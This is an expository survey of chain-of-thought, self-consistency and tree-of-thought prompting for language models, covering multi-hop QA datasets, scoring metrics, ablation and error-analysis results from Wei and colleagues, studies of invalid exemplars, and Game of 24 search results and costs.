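# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting: what they improve, where they fail on multi-hop questions, and why gains differ by task

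## Prompts, chains, trees and multi-hop questions: the basic ideas

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), where it more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school arithmetic problems. Tree-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2023, has the model propose several possible next steps, score the partial solutions and search among them.

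The gains from such methods are uneven. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to a model's prompts. Accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, while accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. To explain that difference, we have to start with how a language model produces text.

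### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is therefore a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

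The program can always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. It can also draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt yields different text on different runs.

Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", later predictions can use the 3 without working it out again. A wrong number stays in the text too. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that models of this kind had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. A chain of thought adds no new mechanism to the model. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, describe reasoning in these systems as repeated next-token prediction.

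### Learning a task from the prompt

A prompt is the text a user or experimenter gives a model. If it contains a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a capable model will usually continue with the French for that word. This is called in-context learning because the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it systematically in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They called a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot", a prompt with one worked example, or exemplar, "one-shot", and a prompt with as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot".

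"Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues argued for something close to recognition, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Models showed in-context learning on a small artificial dataset they built, along with some quirks of large models. The order of the examples mattered, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving several.

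Chain-of-thought prompting originally made a small change to the exemplars. An ordinary exemplar pairs a question with its answer, and Wei and colleagues added the working between the two. The model continues the pattern and also writes out working for the new question. Kojima and colleagues used two prompts instead of exemplars, one to draw out the steps and another, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to extract the final answer.

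### One question under four treatments

A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The first two rows below are based on outputs that Wei and colleagues published; the other two are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Treatment | What the model writes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | "The answer is 27." | 27 (wrong) |
| Chain of thought | 23 − 20 = 3 apples left. 3 + 6 = 9. | 9 |
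| Self-consistency | Five separate chains, which end in 9, 29, 9, 9 and 3 | 9, with three votes of five |
| Tree of thoughts | Three possible first steps: 23 − 20 = 3, 23 + 6 = 29, 20 + 6 = 26. The model rates the third a dead end and continues from the other two: 3 + 6 = 9 and 29 − 20 = 9. | 9 |

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts the four methods into one notation. Let x be the question and y the answer. In direct answering, the model draws y from p(y | x). In a chain of thought, it first writes steps z₁ to zₙ, drawing each zᵢ from p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), and then draws y given the question and all the steps. Self-consistency repeats this k times independently and returns the most frequent y.

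In a tree of thoughts, each partial solution, meaning the question plus the steps so far, can branch into several continuations. The model generates and scores the continuations, and an ordinary search program selects which to keep, drop or return to. Yao and colleagues point out that the simpler methods are limited cases of the tree. A chain is a tree with one branch, and self-consistency is a tree whose branches all start at the question and stay separate until the vote.

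Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its chains, the vote selects the wrong answer. The method also needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, since two essays will hardly ever match. It takes more computation too. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question in their main experiments, so the model wrote roughly forty times as much text.

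But within any one chain, the model still commits to each step as it generates it, a limitation Yao and colleagues wanted to address. Searching helps little with the apples problem, because both sensible first steps lead to 9. A tree helps more when a plausible first step can make the solution impossible and the model can tell that this has happened.

### Hops, bridges and comparisons

School arithmetic problems usually state the facts needed to solve them, but other questions depend on facts found in different places. A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts to reach the answer. A hop is an inference that supplies something the next inference needs. By convention, the last inference, which supplies the answer, also counts as a hop.

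Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The model first has to establish that this is Thom Yorke, and only then can it look for a date. That makes it a bridge question, in which the answer to one part names the subject of the next. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, ask who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln. Neither birth date depends on the other, so the model can find them in either order, but it needs both before it can answer. This is a comparison question: separately found facts must be set against each other. Ho and colleagues also combine the two forms, as when they ask which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*. With arrows for "must be known before", the dependencies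 run as follows:

- Radiohead's singer → Thom Yorke → his date of birth.
- Einstein → his date of birth; Lincoln → his date of birth; both dates → who was born first.
- *La La Land* → its director → date of birth; *Tenet* → its director → date of birth; both dates → which film.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this picture by representing a question as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a reasoning step, and an arrow means that the later step relies critically on the output of the earlier one. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) instead counts hops as the number of separate texts a question requires, however many inferences it takes. By that count, the Einstein and Lincoln example has two hops, although a count of inferences would reach three if it included the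 comparison.

A model can sometimes answer a question that has such a graph while skipping half of it. Trivedi and colleagues found an example in an existing dataset that asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title without identifying the author.

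Trivedi and colleagues use arithmetic to show why shortcuts matter more as questions get longer. If a model performs each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k hops with probability at most pᵏ, which is about 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four hops. If it can guess the last step alone with probability r = 0.7, it is more likely to succeed by guessing than by working through every hop. They therefore want questions for which r is lower than pᵏ.

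### The datasets and how researchers score them

Five datasets recur in the experiments on chains and trees:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, holds 8,500 school arithmetic problems of 2 to 8 steps, with worked solutions in ordinary language.
- HotpotQA, from Yang and colleagues, holds about 113,000 bridge and comparison questions that paid online workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, from Ho and colleagues, holds 192,606 questions generated from templates, with facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata.
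- MuSiQue, from Trivedi and colleagues, holds about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built by joining single-hop questions and filtering out pairs that a trained model could answer by a shortcut.
- StrategyQA, from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, holds 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose steps the wording leaves unstated, so that the title question turns on two dates it never mentions.

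In the three document-based sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the model usually receives several paragraphs with each question. Those that contain needed evidence are called gold documents, and the rest are distractors. HotpotQA's standard setup has two gold paragraphs and eight distractors, chosen because their wording resembles the question. MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs per question, according to *ConRAG* (2026). *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on all 2,417 of MuSiQue's answerable development questions. Because 1,252 of them have two hops and only 405 have four, a single average over MuSiQue mostly reflects its shorter questions.

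For short answers there are two common scores, and *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset, defines both. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, once punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer, with recall, the share of the accepted answer's words that the model produced:

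F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model writes "monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. Precision is 2 out of 2 and recall is 2 out of 4, so F1 is about 0.67. The two scores can differ widely even for people, who reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on *SQuAD*. They differed mostly because people included or left out inessential words. Both scores measure only the final answer, so a correct answer gets full marks even if the chain of reasoning behind it is unsound.

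Classification studies instead apply the same formula to correct and incorrect labels, computing an F1 for each class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. If 90 of 100 messages are harmless and a model labels all of them harmless, its accuracy is 90% but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47, because its F1 for the harmful class is zero.

An early result from Yang and colleagues shows how the bridge dependency affects scores. They trained a neural network for HotpotQA, years before chain-of-thought prompting. When the gold paragraphs were included in the text it was given, the network scored 59.1 F1 on bridge questions and 55.1 on comparison questions. When it had to find the paragraphs in Wikipedia itself, its score fell to 30.4 on bridge questions but only to 50.7 on comparison questions. Searching is harder for bridge questions because they leave one subject unnamed, while comparison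 questions usually name both.

### Models that write chains unasked

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked. It learns to do this in training, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, name DeepSeek-R1 as a pioneer and describe the now dominant recipe as training first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In the resulting reasoning trace, the full sequence of steps written in one response, the model often divides a problem into parts, checks a result or abandons one approach for another. The trace resembles a tree of thoughts written as one continuous text, with no outside program to manage the branches.

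Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the original model, given enough attempts, solved as many problems as the trained version, and other work in which training produced solutions the original never found. Ordinary models can also write steps without a special prompt. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model, forced to start its reply with one of its less likely first tokens, often wrote a step-by-step solution.

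Reasoning models change what a prompting experiment measures. In 2022, researchers compared a model's performance with and without written steps. A reasoning model already writes a long chain without being asked, unless the experimenter can switch this off, so telling it to think step by step may change very little. Other early findings may also be specific to the models tested. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion weights, but Anand and colleagues describe a later training method, BOLT, that brought long chains and strong gains to models of 7 to 70 billion. The earlier claim that models cannot correct their own errors also needs revising, though perhaps less than reasoning traces suggest. In one analysis that Hu and colleagues cite, the model's reflection mostly confirmed the answer it already had and rarely changed the final output.

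## Grade-school word problems: the first chain-of-thought experiments

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand, each with a few sentences of working, and put the same eight before every problem from four arithmetic datasets, including GSM8K. For a fifth dataset, the multiple-choice algebra set AQuA, they took four exemplars from its training data. For direct answering, they left the working out of the exemplars.

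"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested five model families: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The models ranged from 350 million weights to 540 billion in PaLM 540B, and none had extra training for the experiment. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, PaLM 540B got 17.9% right when it answered directly and 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. The previous best score, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems, with a second model checking its solutions. Without that training, GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, and Codex rose from 19.7% to 63.1%.

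The gains outside arithmetic varied more. PaLM 540B improved from 49.0% to 65.3% at working out dates and from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, its score rose by less than two points, and GPT-3's fell by six. A symbolic task required joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Although the exemplars showed only two-word names, PaLM 540B solved 63.0% of four-word names with chain-of-thought prompting, whereas direct answering failed on them.

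### Model size and problem difficulty

Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains, which often lowered their scores. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example, fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

The full results in the paper's appendix make the threshold look less firm. PaLM with 62 billion weights rose from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K, while the larger LaMDA, with 137 billion, rose only from 6.5% to 14.3%. Training probably matters as well as size. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) report that chains brought little gain in preliminary trials of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. But Kojima and colleagues found that their zero-shot prompt did improve that model's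 results, so the role of instruction training is not settled.

The effect of difficulty is clearest in MAWPS, a collection of word problems divided into four subsets. Each cell below gives the percentage correct, first with direct answering and then with a chain of thought.

| MAWPS subset | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 73.2 → 76.2 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
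| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 43.0 → 51.9 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| SingleEq (one equation) | 48.8 → 58.7 | 82.7 → 86.6 | 86.5 → 92.3 |
| MultiArith (several steps) | 7.6 → 44.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 42.2 → 94.7 |

This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 94% of the problems has little left to gain. But LaMDA missed more than a quarter of the one-operation problems and still gained only three points on them, compared with 37 on MultiArith, so the number of steps also seems to matter.

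Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't always help on hard problems either. On AQuA, it lowered LaMDA 137B's accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6%, about what random guessing among five options would give. A chain of thought can only help if the model can carry out most of its steps.

### Three other explanations for the gain

A chain of thought puts an equation on the page, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and fills the prompt with relevant worked material. Any of these could explain the improvement, so Wei and colleagues tested them separately with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see whether the improvement remains. They ran most of the ablations on LaMDA 137B because PaLM and GPT-3 were expensive to query. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

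| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Full chain, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The equation-only version tests whether the sentences add anything to the arithmetic. They clearly do on GSM8K, but on SVAMP and ASDiv, which have shorter problems, the equation alone brings most of the gain. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems are too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It also miscalculated, since the faulty equation equals 9, which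 happens to be the right answer.

The dots were meant to test the effect of extra computation alone. A model does a fixed amount of work per token, so a longer response gives it more computation before it answers. The model wrote one dot for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem, and it scored the same as or slightly lower than when it answered directly. This is only limited evidence that extra computation doesn't explain the gains from chain-of-thought, because an equation is much shorter than a chain of several sentences, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than the chain did.

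The later models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better on common benchmarks with such filler than with direct answering, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Some newer models do benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them.

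*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B did better with filler than with direct answering on three synthetic tasks, but not as well as with ordinary written chains. The choice of filler mattered a great deal. In one multiplication test, lists of animals or fruits cut the model's score from its normal 90.6% to almost zero. Extra computation may therefore account for part of a chain's benefit in some recent models, though the 2022 models showed no sign of this.

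In the last ablation, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, to test whether reading worked solutions is enough to help it use relevant knowledge. It was not, so the steps have to come before the answer. The test cannot show how the steps help. They might advance the calculation or help the model recall relevant facts, and the test cannot separate these explanations because an answer given first benefits from neither.

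All the figures in the table come from a model that failed 86% of GSM8K problems even with full chains. Wei and colleagues also ran the GSM8K ablations on PaLM 540B, where the alternatives again scored well below the full chain.

### Where the wrong chains went wrong

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's incorrect GSM8K solutions and sorted them by how much repair they needed. In 46%, the chain was nearly right: 8% had only a calculation error, 16% had a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 22% were missing one step. In one problem, a cook has two recipes, one with 20 instructions and the other with twice as many. The model correctly found 40 for the second recipe, then gave 40 as the total.

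The remaining 54% had major errors. Nearly all of these 27 chains misread the problem, and eight were also incoherent. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. The model subtracted 30 from 110 and got 80 silver coins. Better arithmetic would not fix such misreadings, and passing LaMDA's equations to a calculator raised its score only from 14.3% to 17.8%. A larger model helped more. PaLM 540B corrected many of the misreadings and missing steps in a sample of 45 errors by PaLM 62B.

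Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning in only one or two (the main text and the appendix give different numbers). This suggests that correct answers in arithmetic usually come from sound reasoning, since a wrong method seldom gives the right number. They warn that faulty reasoning led to correct answers much more often in their multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks.

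### Chains without exemplars

Two extensions soon became standard. The first was the zero-shot prompt from Kojima and colleagues, "Let's think step by step". It raised the GSM8K accuracy of a later, instruction-trained version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. That was far above the 15.6% reached with eight exemplars that gave only answers, though below the 48.7% reached with eight that included reasoning chains.

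Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the wording of the added phrase. "Let's think step by step" scored 78.7% and "First," scored 77.3%, but "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, barely better than adding no phrase. Sometimes the model reached the right answer, kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

Some of the apparent gains came from the way the researchers extracted the answers. On StrategyQA, direct answering seemed to score 12.7%, which is implausibly low for yes-or-no questions, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the gain disappeared, with direct answering at 54.3% and chain-of-thought at 52.3%. The same change made almost no difference on GSM8K, so the arithmetic result is much more reliable.

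### Voting over many chains

The other extension was self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues tested with the eight original exemplars. Using 40 chains per problem instead of one raised PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. Five or ten chains brought most of the benefit. Weak models gained less. For example, UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

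To check whether any vote would work, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the exemplars 40 times and had LaMDA write its single most probable chain each time. Voting over those answers raised its GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%, so the method depends on variety in the reasoning.

They also tried giving more weight to chains the model rated as more probable. This changed almost nothing, because the model's length-adjusted probabilities were very similar for right and wrong solutions. Agreement between chains was more informative. Answers were more often correct when more chains agreed, so the size of the majority gives a rough measure of confidence.

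Voting could improve accuracy even on a task where a single chain reduced it. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when answering directly, 81.0% with a single chain, and 88.4% with self-consistency, which took a vote over 40 chains. The comparison somewhat favors self-consistency, since direct answering had only one attempt.

### What exemplars teach

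If one short sentence can recover most of the gain, models may be learning less from the exemplars than it seems. Wang, Min and colleagues (not the group behind self-consistency) tested this by rewriting the exemplars so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one original problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many remain. The rewritten solution first subtracts 32 from 42, later uses a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem, and still reaches the correct answer, 39.

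On 800 GSM8K problems, the same instruction-trained GPT-3 scored 15.4% with direct answering, 48.5% with valid chains and 39.5% with the nonsensical ones, so the invalid exemplars kept about 73% of the gain. The model's own reasoning was still mostly sensible, and its steps were nearly always valid when it got the answer right. The score fell much further, to 23.1%, when the exemplars' steps were out of order, and to 11.0%, below direct answering, when their working had nothing to do with their own questions.

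Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed the symbols in chain-of-thought exemplars. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B scored 10.1% with direct answering and 27.4% with ordinary chains. It still scored 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the exemplars, but deleting the numbers eliminated the gain. The exemplars apparently had to show where quantities belong in a solution, and their particular values hardly mattered.

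Similar results appeared on other tasks and with stronger models. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, illogical chains performed nearly as well as valid ones and better than direct answering. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), GPT-4 scored 89.5% on GSM8K after exemplars with invalid reasoning, nearly the same as with valid ones.

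Chain-of-thought exemplars from another subject help more when their answer format matches that of the test questions. Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 exemplars from CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and tested it on arithmetic. On AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from AQuA exemplars. On MultiArith, which asks for a number, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with matching exemplars.

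By contrast, Mishra and Thakkar (2023), in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Language Models*, found that wrong numbers in the exemplars often lowered GPT-3's accuracy below that of direct answering. At times the model copied the errors, writing that 2 + 4 = 8 and that 18 / 8 is 2, but still gave the correct final answer. Their student project spread 1,150 questions over eleven datasets and counted any answer in an unexpected format as wrong, which may have exaggerated the harm. On GSM8K, however, exemplars with wrong numbers still beat direct answering, in line with the other studies. The harm was greatest on easier problems, where valid chains had added little, which suggests that bad exemplars can mislead a model on problems it could have solved without a chain.

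By 2025, newer models had seen a great deal of step-by-step working in training, so *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exemplars still added anything. It covered recent open-weight models, including the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with or without exemplars.

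Exemplars at first seemed to help on GSM8K. But common scoring programs took the last number in a response as the answer, while models without exemplars often put the answer inside a box command, as the prompt had asked, so the programs marked some correct answers wrong. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the zero-shot prompt did as well as eight exemplars or better in most cases, whichever method they used to choose the exemplars. Where exemplars did better on GSM8K, the gain was around 0.2 points. Exemplars written by stronger models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did better than traditional ones but seldom better than the zero-shot prompt.

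The older and weaker models LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2 still improved significantly with exemplars, even under the corrected scoring. This fits the 2022 results, which came from models that rarely wrote out steps unless the prompt led them to. Exemplars get such models to write out steps, which newer models already do without them.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that strong models largely ignore exemplars. Their best evidence is that Qwen2.5-72B did just as well when "XXX" replaced half the text of its exemplars. Another of their results is harder to reconcile with this claim. LLaMA3.1-8B's total number of mistakes on GSM8K differed by only one between eight exemplars and none, but it missed only 91 problems in both conditions, and the exemplars changed whether it was right on 183 others.

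## The Game of 24: what tree-of-thought search adds and what it costs

Yao and colleagues looked for problems where an early mistake makes later steps fail, to find out what a tree of thoughts adds to chains and voting. Their main choice was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. A poor first move can leave three numbers that cannot make 24.

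A Game of 24 puzzle has only 1,152 possible search paths (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*), so an ordinary program can try them all almost instantly. The experiment tests how well a language model searches when it has to generate and judge the moves itself.

### Four design choices

Anyone building a tree of thoughts has to decide how big each step is, how the model generates and evaluates steps, and in what order the program explores them.

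Yao and colleagues call each step a "thought". A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good, different options, but big enough for the model to evaluate whether it brings the solution closer. A single token is usually too small to evaluate. In the Game of 24, a thought is one equation, so every solution takes three thoughts.

The model can generate candidates in two ways. It can sample them by running the same prompt several times independently, which suits long thoughts such as paragraphs because two samples will rarely match. Short thoughts would often repeat, so for those the model proposes a list of different candidates in one response.

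The model can also judge partial solutions in two ways. It can value each one separately, giving it a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare several and vote for the most promising. Voting works better for prose that is hard to score on its own. Asking the model several times and combining the results makes either method more consistent but takes more computation.

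The last choice is the search order. Breadth-first search advances all surviving branches together:

1. Start with the question as the only partial solution.
2. Have the model generate possible next steps for every partial solution still in play.
3. Have it score all the extended solutions, keep the *b* best and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

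The number *b* is the breadth. Depth-first search instead follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the score falls too low, then backtracks to the previous branching point to try the next candidate. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for the Game of 24, where solutions are short, and depth-first search for crosswords.

### One round with 4, 9, 10 and 13

Suppose the model proposes six first equations and quickly tries a few ways to reach 24 with the numbers left after each one. The candidates and labels are invented, but the arithmetic is correct.

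| Proposed equation | Numbers left | Quick trial | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 | sure |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 3 + 4 + 9 = 16; 3 × 9 − 4 = 23 | maybe |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | 22 + 10 − 4 = 28; 22 − 10 + 4 = 16 | maybe |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 10 + 13 + 13 = 36; 13 + 13 − 10 = 16 | impossible |
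| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | 130 is too big | impossible |

With a breadth of 3, the program keeps both "sure" candidates and one "maybe". The labels are rough, since 3, 4 and 9 can still make 24, as (9 − 3) × 4, while 4, 10 and 22 cannot. Rough labels do little harm as long as the program keeps a good candidate. In the next round the model might extend 4, 4, 10 with 10 − 4 = 6, and in the last round 4 × 6 = 24. A chain of thought that began with 4 + 9 would have to continue from 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

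### Results on 100 games

Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people need to solve them. They tested GPT-4 on the games ranked 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. In the tree search, the model labeled each candidate three times.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
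| Up to 10 revisions, with feedback on whether the answer is right | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% |

Chain-of-thought prompting did slightly worse than direct answering on the Game of 24, although it did better on school arithmetic. About 60% of the chains had failed after the first equation, in effect after three words such as "4 + 9". The wording of a school problem usually suggests where to start, but in the Game of 24 the model has to guess, and it gets only one guess per chain.

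The result for the tree with breadth 1 is perhaps the most informative. This tree keeps only one partial solution at a time and never returns to an earlier one, so it hardly searches. Yet it solved 45% of the games, so more than half of the tree's improvement came from proposing several next steps and judging them before choosing, and the rest came from the additional branches.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, reran the experiment on the same 100 games with a slightly later version of GPT-4. They got 65% at breadth 1, 77% at breadth 3 and 74% at breadth 5, so the extra branches mattered even less than in the original experiment.

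### A fair comparison of costs

A tree uses far more computation than one chain, and that alone might explain its success. Yao and colleagues therefore compared it with 100 chains per game. The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains generated 6,700, yet the chains included a correct answer in only 49% of the games.

The best-of-100 figure is a generous measure of chain-of-thought prompting because it counts a game as solved if any of the 100 answers is right. This assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right answer. The assumption is reasonable for this puzzle, since a few lines of code can check an equation, but for many other questions, recognizing the right answer is about as hard as finding it. Without a checker, taking the most common of the 100 answers solved 9% of games, while tree-of-thought search solved 74% with GPT-4 evaluating its own output.

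The chains' successes were spread unevenly across the games. At least one of the 100 chains succeeded in 49% of the games, and none did in the rest. If every chain had an independent 4% chance on every game, at least one would have succeeded in 98% of them. Further sampling would probably have helped only slowly on the unsolved games.

The tree cost $0.74 per game, against $0.47 for 100 chains, but the published token counts do not account for the tree's price. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand generated tokens, according to Wang, Jain and colleagues. At those prices the chains do come to $0.47, but the tree, with the 1,400 prompt tokens that Yao and colleagues list, comes to only $0.37. A price of $0.74 implies about 13,700 prompt tokens, so the 1,400 is probably a slip for 14,000. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) puts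 the tree's total at 19,200 tokens per game, including prompts, which equals the sum of 5,500 generated tokens and 13,700 prompt tokens.

So the tree search generated somewhat less text than 100 chains but processed about twice as many tokens overall, because every round of proposing and judging needs new prompts. Claims about its efficiency therefore depend on whether one counts prompt tokens. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for instance, cites a nearly fourfold saving over parallel sampling on this puzzle.

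The tree still led with GPT-4 when Wang, Jain and colleagues reran the comparison and measured performance against budget. It reached 74%, while 100 chains reached 17% when the method had to choose one answer and 56% with a perfect checker. The tree's lead was unusual, since on five other datasets self-consistency usually matched or beat more elaborate methods, such as debates between several copies of a model, when given the same budget.

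With the weaker GPT-3.5, which method did better depended on how answers were checked. Tree-of-thought search solved 25% of the games and self-consistency 4%, but when a game counted as solved if any of the answers produced was correct, self-consistency led 46% to 35%. The paper's text describes tree-of-thought search as lagging far behind self-consistency with this model, which fits only the second comparison.

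### Which parts do the work

Yao and colleagues tested backtracking on 20 small crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. Depth-first search got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles completely, while chain-of-thought prompting got 15.6% of the words right. Without backtracking, the model kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, and it got only 20% of the words right. This is good evidence for backtracking, although the comparison wasn't perfectly even because the reduced version stopped after 20 steps and the full search could take 100.

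Pruning, which abandons a branch once the model judges a remaining clue impossible, had a more mixed effect. Without it, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%. But the unpruned search came across complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search had missed. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it didn't know a rare word. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

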